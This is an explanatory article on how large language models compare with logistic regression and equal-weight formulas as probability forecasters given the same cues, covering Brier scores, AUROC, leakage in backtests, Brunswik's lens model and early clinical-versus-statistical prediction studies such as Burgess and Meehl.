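# Large language models and simple statistical models as forecasters on the same inputs

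## What counts as a comparison on the same inputs

Forecasting researchers distinguish between predicting from a fixed formula and predicting by weighing the information about a case as a whole. For about seventy years they have compared human judges with formulas on the same case files, and the formulas have mostly done better. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give researchers reason to repeat the comparison. These models learn from an enormous body of general text, and given a description of almost any case, they can estimate the probability of almost any outcome without a formula written for that purpose.

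A cue is one piece of information about a case, such as an age, a test score or last month's value. Mechanical combination uses a fixed formula to turn cues into a forecast; older texts call it actuarial or statistical prediction. In holistic judgment, which older texts call clinical prediction, a person or a language model makes a forecast from the cues without a fixed formula.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, compared a logistic regression with three language models on students at Huangshan University in China. The inputs were fourteen cues for each student: sex, age, an anxiety score, two scores for how the student handles unwelcome thoughts and feelings, and nine scores from a symptom checklist. The outcome was whether the student scored at least 53 points on a separate depression questionnaire,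 which was not included in the inputs. The students had already completed that questionnaire, but forecasts of a hidden outcome can be scored in the same way as forecasts of a future one. The logistic regression received the cues as columns of numbers, while GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all fast models with reasoning mode off, received them as a short written profile. Each forecaster returned a probability.

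Logistic regression is a formula that adds up weighted cues and converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the cues and the b's are the weights. A sum of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, a sum of 1 becomes 73%, and a sum of −1 becomes 27%. The weights come from past cases with known outcomes; Yang and colleagues used 1,560 first-year students. Any formula can fit chance patterns in the cases used to set its weights, so researchers test it out of sample, on other cases. At Huangshan, these were 2,186 second-year students. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) includes a regression that uses only age and number of earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. Its weights come from 6,214 defendants, and 1,000 others serve as the test.

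A researcher can get a probability from a language model in two ways: by asking for a number, or by posing a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter as its next word. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used both methods on US census records rewritten as text. The two methods can give quite different figures. A regression with fixed weights gives the same cues the same probability every time, but a language model's answer may change when the same question is repeated. Yang and colleagues sent each of 2,258 third-year profiles to the GPT model ten times, and for 23.6% of the students the ten answers fell on both sides of 50%.

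### Scoring a probability

Suppose an event happens in one of five cases. The base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happened, is 0.2. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.6 to the case in which the event happened and 0.1 to each of the others. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to that case and 0.5 to each of the others. A constant forecast at the base rate gives 0.2 to all five.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score is (0.4² + 4 × 0.1²) / 5 = 0.04 for A, (0.1² + 4 × 0.5²) / 5 = 0.202 for B, and (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16 for the constant.

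| Forecast | For the event | For each non-event | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.202 | 1 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A and B both rank the event above all four non-events, so both score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of B's would not change its score.

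The skill score is the share by which a forecast reduces the error of a stated reference forecast, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the reference's. Compared with the constant forecast, A reduces the error by 75% and B increases it by 26%. B ranks the cases perfectly but scores worse than the constant, which ignores differences between cases, because B assigns a 50% probability to four events that did not happen.

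Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 10% of the cases given a forecast of 10% should turn out to be events. The usual summary measure sorts forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed share of events in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Five cases are far too few for a serious estimate, but the table already shows an oddity of the measure, because the constant forecast scores perfectly and A does not. Cruz and colleagues note that a forecast which always repeats the base rate is calibrated by definition. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to five front-runners, one of whom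 wins, and about 0.5% to the rest is worse calibrated but far more useful. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecast as better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

The Brier score can mislead when a test mixes common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and repeats the base rate on the others scores 0.125. One who repeats the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions scores about 0.1 and looks better. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

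The Huangshan results contain a real forecaster B. Gemini 3 Flash, with no solved cases in its prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.814, not far below the regression's 0.844. Its Brier score was 0.294. Since 24.4% of the test students passed the threshold, a constant at that rate would have scored about 0.185. With four solved cases in the prompt the model's AUROC barely moved, to 0.834, while its Brier score fell to 0.167, so most of the improvement lay in the level of the probabilities and little in the ranking. (The longer prompt also changed the instructions and displayed sample probabilities, so the solved cases may not deserve all the credit.)

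The regression's Brier score, 0.174, was hardly better than the constant forecast's. An ordinary logistic regression has an intercept that makes its average forecast equal to the base rate in the solved cases, but Yang and colleagues used a setting that gives the rarer outcome as much total weight as the common one, which pushes the probabilities up. GPT-5.4 mini with four solved cases had a better Brier score than the regression, 0.153, but ranked the students slightly less well. Its better score is probably due more to the regression's setting than to the language model.

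Scores that first convert probabilities into yes or no also depend on the cutoff. The same XGBoost model, which adds up the output of hundreds of small decision trees, found 31.6% of the positive students with a cutoff of 50% and 87.1% with a cutoff of 17.4%, but the lower cutoff produced many more false alarms.

### Three meanings of "same inputs"

The phrase can mean just that both forecasters receive the same cues for the case at hand. In this sense, the regression is on equal terms with Gemini when Gemini gets no solved cases of the task, a setup researchers call zero-shot. If Gemini wins, general knowledge has made up for the lack of task data, which is a strong result. A loss is harder to interpret, because Gemini may have weighed the cues poorly or may only have lacked the data on the 1,560 students.

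A stricter test also gives both sides the same solved past cases, which the regression uses to set its weights and the language model receives in its prompt. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4 to 64 solved rows across dozens of data tables. The condition is easy to miss. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), researchers gave language models 50 solved cases of criminal defendants, described in wording meant for human judges, but compared the answers with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that was not derived from those cases.

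When both forecasters get the same solved cases, a difference in accuracy partly reflects how each one uses them. It still doesn't isolate how well each one combines cues, because a language model can also use the meaning of a column name such as "prior offences", while a regression uses only the values in the column. Replacing the names with generic labels removes most of that advantage. Grushina and colleagues found that context reduced the number of solved cases a language model needed only when the prompt included both the real column names and a plain description of the task. Including just one of these could give worse results than including neither.

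In many practical comparisons, both models get the same numbers, but the language model also gets text that the statistical model cannot use, such as a doctor's note or a product review. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that numerical baselines need an extra step to extract features from such text. On eight industrial datasets with free-text columns, Grushina and colleagues found that zero-shot language models outperformed TabPFN-3 Plus, a neural network built for tables, even when it had 16 solved cases. GPT-4o mini reached an AUROC of 0.677 on all the inputs, 0.687 on the text alone and 0.640 on the other columns alone, so the text alone was enough to produce the result. This is a good reason to use a language model on such data, but it isn't evidence that the model combines a given set of cues better than a formula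 does. Testing that would require coding the text into cues and giving them to the regression as well. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), every model received the same clinical record, but the comparators were a constant rate and other language models, so the study doesn't show how well a regression on coded records would have performed.

### Different pasts

Even in the strictest of these designs, the two models learn from different data. The regression's weights are fitted to outcomes of the task itself, while the language model's parameters come from a large body of general text that may barely cover the task. Yang and colleagues told their models to use only the cues in the prompt and no outside knowledge. Unless the prompt includes cases with known outcomes, a model cannot follow that instruction literally, because it needs outside knowledge to judge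 how much an anxiety score matters.

Grushina and colleagues roughly estimated how many solved cases a language model's general knowledge can replace. On the simpler of their datasets, a zero-shot language model did about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 solved cases, but on more complex ones the advantage disappeared. The estimate is somewhat generous because they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, a correction that a user with no solved cases would not know to make. A hospital or a bank can also supply hundreds or thousands of solved cases, far more than 16. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that zero-shot models ranked cancer patients less well than a statistical model trained on the task, for every cancer type and in both groups of patients. It recommends zero-shot models mainly where nobody can build such a statistical model.

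A zero-shot model most obviously lacks the base rate. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four language models on 31 tables of data and found that the probabilities for a given task were often consistently too high or consistently too low, although the models ranked the cases well. A few cases with known outcomes can correct much of this error.

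A language model's general knowledge may also add nothing. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a case study of reoffending, chosen because language models are trained on so much writing about the subject. When the study put the model's forecasts into a regression with the ordinary cues, the forecasts explained nothing further. None of the original cues predicted much either, so reoffending was hard to forecast in this case by any method.

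### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the outcome, or information from after the forecast date, reaches the forecaster. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, where a cue contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the language model's training text already covers the outcome. Both kinds can affect a language model, but only feature leakage can affect a regression fitted on earlier cases.

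The clean way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take years, so researchers mostly run backtests, in which they ask the model to forecast from a past date and score it on what has happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways backtests can go wrong. One is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but a backtest run in 2025 could include it only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. This kind of flaw affected at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in a later one by Tao and colleagues.

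Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns results about American politics, an association that dates from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages carry the wrong date, and the search engine ranks results with its present-day algorithm. Human forecasts can leak as well. If a model's training text or search results include the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events, a model that matches the crowd may only be copying it.

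Testing a model on events after its official training cutoff doesn't guarantee that it hasn't seen the outcomes. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, yet when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in mid-November. They concede that it could have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. Researchers can also use the wrong cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) labels questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as post-cutoff for four Claude models, but its own table gives three of them a later cutoff, in one case January 2026, so the label is safe only for Claude Opus 4.1.

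The standard check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied this check to five leading models. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have seen an answer, yet four of the five failed. Models have more legitimate knowledge about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern in scores as memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish legitimate knowledge from memorised answers.

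They also show why a little leakage matters. If a leaked forecast lies a fraction w of the way from the forecast made without leakage to the true outcome, its squared error is (1 − w)² of the original, so moving halfway cuts squared error by 75%. Their remedies use outside information, either a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff or a second model with an earlier cutoff as a control. Instructing a model to ignore later events does not reliably work.

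None of this proves that published results are wrong, as Paleka and colleagues say themselves. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the standard check would have flagged. But when a language model beats a regression on a back-dated test, the result is still hard to interpret, because only the language model could have seen the answers.

### The choice of comparator

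How much a model shows by beating a baseline depends on how hard the baseline is to beat. A constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions, and a model can beat it just by giving low probabilities, because most of the things people ask about do not happen. The base rate is harder to beat. Li and colleagues gave models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 against 0.216 for the base rate, a skill score of 11% to 15%. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5 7B, did worse than the base rate, at 0.234. Opus 4.1, the only Claude model with a safe cutoff, had the best score of all, so leakage is unlikely to explain the margin.

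Their base rate came from the outcomes of the test questions, which no forecaster has in advance. At Huangshan, the rate known beforehand was the first-year students' 16.3%. Always forecasting that rate would have scored about 0.191 on the second-year students, compared with 0.185 for the second-years' own rate, which was known only afterwards.

For a quantity that changes over time, such as a price or a monthly count, the natural baseline is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. It uses one cue and needs no fitting. If a model beats the long-run average but not persistence, its advantage over the average may come only from the series changing slowly.

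A regression takes a weighted sum of all the cues. A language model given the same cues and the same cases with known outcomes can beat it only by adding outside knowledge or by combining the cues better. Flexible machine learning programs like XGBoost help to tell which, because they can find curved relationships and interactions among the cues without using their meanings. If a language model beats the regression but loses to XGBoost, the cues probably held a pattern that the regression missed, and outside knowledge isn't needed to explain the result. At Huangshan, XGBoost had the best Brier score of any forecaster, 0.129.

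However, flexible methods are not always stronger baselines. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of blood clots in the deep veins, compared five models fitted to the same task. Two logistic regressions and a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.84. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.81 and overestimated the risk for some patients. A language model could therefore have outperformed the random forest and still done worse than logistic regression.

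## Why a simple formula is hard to beat, in theory

Judges rarely forecast better than a weighted sum of cues, even though the sum leaves out much of what a careful judge might notice about a case. Psychologists usually explain this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to study perception and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. In this model, a judge cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from the cues, which act as a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman et al., 2025) describes Hammond's study, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median psychologist's estimates correlated at 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

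Correlation is the usual measure of accuracy in this literature. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts, so adding 20 points to a psychologist's forecast for every patient would not change it.

### The lens model equation

Researchers fit two regressions to the same cases. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's forecasts from the same cues. Each regression leaves a residual, the part that a weighted sum of the cues does not reproduce. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use the equation in the form that Tucker published in 1964:

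r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R_e | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.6 |
| R_s | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's forecasts | 0.8 |
| G | Correlation between the two weighted sums | 0.9 |
| C | Correlation between the two residuals | 0.1 |
| r_a | The judge's accuracy, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes | 0.48 |

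The equation follows from how regression works. If the outcomes and the forecasts are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum for the outcomes has a standard deviation of R_e. Its residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − R_e²), because the two variances add up to 1. The same holds for the forecasts, with R_s in place of R_e. A regression residual is uncorrelated with every cue, so it is also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. The judge's forecasts can therefore correlate with the outcomes only through the two weighted sums or through the two residuals.

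In the example, the weighted sums contribute 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 and the residuals contribute 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, so the judge's accuracy is 0.48. A linear model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency. Its R_s is therefore 1, the residual term disappears, and its accuracy is G × R_e = 0.54. The best linear rule also has the right weights, so its accuracy is 0.60.

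The judge can make up the difference only with a higher C. Reaching 0.54 would require a C of (0.54 − 0.432) / 0.48 = 0.225, more than twice its value in the example, and matching the best linear rule would require a C of 0.35.

Psychologists call R_s consistency, but it can fall below 1 for two reasons. The judge may give different answers to the same cues, which is noise, or may consistently follow a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as counting a high anxiety score only when the student is young. Noise adds nothing to accuracy, but such a rule raises C if the outcome follows the same pattern.

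C can also be positive because the judge has information that the regression lacks. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter supplied the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out themselves. They attribute the difference to information missing from the regressions. So unless the judge and the regression had the same cues, a positive C is not evidence that the judge combined them better.

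### Judgmental bootstrapping

Judgmental bootstrapping means replacing a judge with a linear model fitted to that judge's own forecasts. It needs only cases that the judge has rated, not past outcomes. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using linear models to find out how corn judges reached their ratings.

The copy can be more accurate than the original because it drops the judge's whole residual, which is mostly noise if C is low. It loses whatever was useful in the residual too. Rearranging the equation shows that the copy wins as long as

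C < G × R_e / √(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s))

With the example's values, the right-hand side is 0.225, as before. If R_s rises to 0.95, the right-hand side falls to about 0.11, so a very regular judge needs only a little insight beyond the weighted sum to beat the copy. The copy's possible advantage over such a judge is also small, because there is little noise to remove.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, most of them laboratory experiments. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and that of the linear models of those judges averaged 0.64. (*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports a lower average for judges, 0.42 across 43 tasks.) C averaged 0.05. With the other terms at their averages (0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e and 0.80 for R_s), C would have to be about 0.35 for the judges to match the models.

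Experts came closer to the break-even point. Their C averaged 0.17, but their weights matched the outcome less well than novices' weights did, and their average values put the break-even point at about 0.23. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, go further, writing that the residual part of judgment is unrelated to accuracy. That claim seems too strong for experts, unless all of the 0.17 came from extra information.

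These averages probably overstate how well the linear models do by a little. Many experiments did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0 for those. They also did not test the linear models on new cases, which they call the only real test.

### Equal and random weights

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation of bootstrapping he had given a year earlier, writing "I was wrong." He had argued that judges know roughly the right weights but apply them unevenly, as bootstrapping seems to show. On that account, a judge may weigh aptitude and past grades correctly, but fatigue, headaches and boredom also affect the ratings, and a linear model leaves these influences out.

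A test with random weights changed Dawes's mind. An assistant put all the cues on a common scale and reversed cues where necessary so that higher values went with higher outcomes. The assistant then drew the size of every weight at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each set of data. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the outcome from his 1974 paper with Corrigan, as reported in his 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

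| Outcome | Judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
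| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row. In 1972 Dawes wrote that random weights also beat the models of the judges on average in each example, but his figures support this in only three of the five rows, and two of those rows use the same 90 students. The 1979 wording, that random weights perform about as well as the models, is safer. Even this weaker claim undermines the earlier explanation, because random weights contain no expertise except the direction of each cue.

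Equal weights did even better, because averaging many random-weight forecasts produces the equal-weight forecast. When several forecasts each correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it more strongly than the individual forecasts do on average.

#### Why the weights matter so little

Take two cues, X and Y, both with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the best rule is X + 2Y. A forecaster gets the weights the wrong way round and uses 2X + Y. If the correlation between the cues is ρ, the correlation between the two rules is

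G = (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

With the weights reversed, G is 0.80 for unrelated cues, the figure Dawes gives, and 0.93 for cues with a correlation of 0.5. The accuracy of any weighted sum is G × R_e, so a forecaster who reverses the weights keeps 80% of the best rule's accuracy in the first case and 93% in the second. A forecaster who uses equal weights, X + Y, keeps 95% and 98%.

Cues that describe people often correlate positively. Test scores and school grades, for example, both reflect ability and motivation, so a student who is high on one tends to be high on the other, and it matters little which gets more weight. But if the correlation between the cues is −0.5, a forecaster who swaps the two weights keeps only half of the best rule's accuracy. Giving a cue the wrong sign is worse still. With unrelated cues, the rule X − 2Y has a correlation of −0.6 with the best rule, X + 2Y, and ranks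 the cases largely backwards.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, makes the same argument with squared error. If the best weight for a cue is β and the forecaster uses a, the rule explains (β − a)² less of the outcome's variance. A mistake of 0.1 reduces the variance explained by only 1% of the total. Wainer then supposes that the best weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 while the forecaster uses 0.5 for every cue, and he puts the average loss at 1/96 of the variance per cue. The figure should be 1/48, the variance of a weight spread evenly over that range. His conclusion still holds, because with three unrelated cues the loss is about 6% of the variance, while the best weights explain about 81%.

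Dawes argues that the best weighted sum is usually a good forecast because most cues in these tasks are related to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. For example, applicants with higher test scores tend to do better regardless of their grades. A weighted sum approximates such relationships well even when they are not straight lines. Measurement error in the cues improves the approximation by turning sharp thresholds into gradual slopes. Where an outcome peaks at a middle value of some cue, a person can recode the cue as the distance from that value. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that forecasters need to know which variables to look at and then how to add them.

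#### Why estimated weights can do worse

Chance patterns and unusual cases in past data can distort a regression's weights but not equal weights, which are set without using that data. Equal weights do introduce a fixed error, but it is usually small.

Suppose, for example, that there are six unrelated cues, one with a true weight of 0.4 and five with a weight of 0.2. The best rule then has an accuracy of 0.60, and equal weights reach 0.57. A weight estimated from n past cases has a random error whose square averages about (1 − R_e²) / n, which is 0.64 / n here. With 60 past cases, the regression's accuracy on new cases is about 0.55, so equal weights are more accurate. With 300 cases, the regression's accuracy is about 0.59. The two methods are equally accurate at a little over 100 cases, or about 17 per cue.

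Dawes says estimated weights start to win at 15 or 20 cases per cue, though the exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the cues correlate. His table fits this fairly well. Regression won easily on the 861 patients, who had 11 scores each, and lost on the 90 Illinois students, who had 10 cues each. It also lost on the Oregon faculty ratings, which covered 111 students with only three cues, but Dawes had estimated those weights from half of the students.

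A regression may thus be the wrong formula to compare with a language model when both are given only a few solved cases. A table with ten columns would need 150 or more solved rows to reach Dawes's range, far more than Grushina and colleagues supplied. An equal-weight sum needs no solved cases, only a person to choose the direction of each cue, so it is the natural formula to compare with a zero-shot language model.

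### Broken-leg cues

The best theoretical argument for a judge over a formula comes from Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction started the long comparison between the two. If a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema on Friday evening, but the judge learns that he has just broken his leg, the judge should ignore the formula. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact about one case that a judge can use but a formula does not contain.

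Regression cannot easily use such facts. There are a great many possible ones, and if a fact appears in only two or three past cases, regression cannot reliably estimate its weight. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding whatever cues the judges consider important to the formula and checking whether they help, but this works only for facts that recur.

The difficulty for the judge is telling a broken leg from a fact that merely seems important. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the judge may reverse any answer. A reversal corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. If a share h of N reversals are correct, the number of right answers changes by

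N × (2h − 1)

so the judge gains only if more than half of the reversals are correct. A judge who picked cases at random would be correct in 20% of them. To gain anything, the judge has to find cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

Suppose that the 1,000 cases include ten real broken legs and that the judge's reversals are correct in nine of them. The number of correct answers rises from 800 to 808. Now suppose the judge also reverses 40 other answers because of facts that seem decisive but have no bearing on the outcome. The formula was right in 32 of those cases and wrong in 8, so the total falls by 24, to 784. The judge recognised nearly every broken leg and still did worse than the formula alone. Thirteen reversals of this second kind would, on average, have cancelled almost the whole gain.

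Reversing the formula's answer for an irrelevant reason does less harm when the formula is weak. If the formula is right in only 550 of the 1,000 cases, each such reversal loses 0.1 correct answers on average, compared with 0.6 before, so it takes 80 of them to cancel a gain of 8. Judges can therefore override the formula more freely where outcomes are hard to predict. But in the few settings that Dawes and colleagues could cite in 1993, people who saw a formula's output and could revise it did worse than the formula.

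A judge working with probabilities can move a forecast part of the way instead of reversing it. Under the Brier score, a move helps on average if the true probability is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Lowering a forecast from 0.9 to 0.7 helps if the true probability is below 0.8, but lowering it to 0.1 helps only if the true probability is below 0.5. A cautious judge can therefore gain from weaker evidence, although the gain is also smaller.

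Dawes and colleagues point out that if the formula predicts better even when the judge has information it lacks, that is clear evidence in the formula's favour. If the judge predicts better, the extra information may be the reason, so the result does not show that the judge combines information better.

### Applying the theory to language models

The lens model equation uses only cues, forecasts and outcomes, so it applies unchanged to a language model. Language models have close counterparts to several of the human weaknesses it describes. For example, variation between repeated answers, such as GPT-5.4 mini's at Huangshan, lowers R_s and therefore accuracy, as it does in people.

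The wording of a prompt has a different effect, because researchers usually use the same wording for every case. Changing it may shift the weight the model gives a cue across all cases or raise every probability at once. Averaging answers to the same prompt does not remove this effect, though averaging across different wordings may remove part of it.

A zero-shot language model has no outcomes from which to learn how much weight to give each cue, so its weights may well be wrong. The arithmetic of equal weights suggests that this should not damage its ranking of cases much, provided that its general knowledge gives it the right direction for most cues. However, its probabilities could still be too high or too low overall. Gemini 3 Flash showed this pattern at Huangshan, where it ranked cases well but had a poor Brier score. An equal-weight formula also only ranks cases, and somebody has to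 supply a base rate and a scale to turn its scores into probabilities.

Outside knowledge can help a language model identify which direction a cue points and recognize a broken leg, especially when the input includes text. The arithmetic of reversals still applies, so a model that flags something unusual in every profile will make many mistaken exceptions, however much outside knowledge it has. A C close to zero would explain why the language model's forecasts added nothing in the case study of reoffending.

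Other reasons that people do worse than formulas do not apply to language models, which do not get tired or bored. Dawes mentions that a run of strong or weak applications can affect how a judge rates the next one, but this cannot happen to a language model that receives each case in a separate prompt. A researcher can also give the model the same case a hundred times for little money and average the answers, which would not work with an admissions committee because its members would remember the applicant.

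Averaging many of a judge's answers can beat judgmental bootstrapping, because it removes only the noise in the residual, whereas a linear copy of the judge also removes the useful parts. In the worked example, the residual makes up 36% of the variance of the judge's forecasts. If half of that variance is noise that differs from one answer to the next, averaging raises accuracy from 0.48 to 0.53, slightly below the linear copy's 0.54. If five-sixths of it is noise, averaging raises accuracy to 0.57, above the copy. The best linear rule is more accurate in both cases, at 0.60.

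Bootstrapping a language model is also easy, because it can rate thousands of real or invented cases. The human judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made an average of 88 judgments each, which is few for estimating a dozen weights. Even a close fit would not show that the language model works by adding up weighted cues, because, as Dawes warns, linear models fit judgments too easily to be good evidence of how a judge thinks. If the copy forecast accurately, that would not prove that the language model had good weights either, since random weights with the right signs did about as well as the copies of human judges. The copy would have to beat an equal-weight sum of the same cues to show that.

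## Human judges against formulas given the same case information

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published what seems to be the first direct comparison of a formula with expert judges. He studied 3,000 offenders on parole from three Illinois prisons. His formula used 21 recorded facts about each offender, such as age and number of earlier offences. It counted the facts that experts considered favourable or unfavourable, giving each the same weight. Prison psychiatrists forecast the same outcomes informally. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes this study and two others from the early debate. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces long extracts from the book in which Meehl first brought such comparisons together.

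### The studies before 1954

| Study | Judges | Forecast and measure | Judges | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess, 1928 | Prison psychiatrists | Success on parole, share of forecasts correct | 85% and 80% | 76% |
| | | Failure on parole, share of forecasts correct | 30% and 51% | 69% |
| Chauncey, 1936 | Three members of the Harvard dean's office | Grades of 100 students, correlation | All between 0.60 and 0.70 | Between 0.60 and 0.70, second of the four |
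| Wittman, 1941 | Hospital psychiatrists | Result of electroshock therapy in 343 patients, share correct | 45% | 81% |
| Sarbin, 1943 | Five university counsellors | Grades of 73 men, correlation | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| | | Grades of 89 women, correlation | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Burgess's psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally when they forecast success and much worse when they forecast failure. They could answer "doubtful", while the tally had to make a forecast for everyone. Their percentages therefore leave out an unknown number of the harder cases, which probably makes the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

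Sarbin's formula used two cues, rank in the high school class and a college aptitude score, weighted using data from an earlier group of students. The counsellors had both cues, further test scores, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form covering topics from hobbies to the books in the student's home, and an interview of their own. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the formula and the counsellors did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl call the difference among the men significant. With only 73 men, a gap between 0.35 and 0.45 could easily be chance, so the 1954 reading seems safer. Even on that reading, the additional information gave the counsellors no detectable advantage.

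Wittman's study had by far the largest gap. Her scale combined 30 cues, ranging from the duration of the illness to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character, and she chose the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier research. The overall percentages in the table average the hit rates Grove and Meehl give for five grades of outcome, weighted by the number of patients in each. If a hit means naming the right grade, a forecaster who always answered "unimproved" would have been right 41% of the time, almost as often as the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier forecasts influenced their later outcome ratings, which would have raised the psychiatrists' score.

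Another study in Meehl's book, by Melton, separately scored 14 counsellors' forecasts of the grades of 543 new students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-cue regression and three were more accurate, though not significantly. Counsellors who saw the regression's forecast before giving their own tended to do worse than the regression, though the difference was of borderline significance. Seeing the forecast still brought the weaker counsellors up to the level of the better ones.

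Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the judges or more accurate. The exception was later found to contain a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a severe mental illness, and Meehl, more cautious than his later reputation suggests, didn't think they justified a general law.

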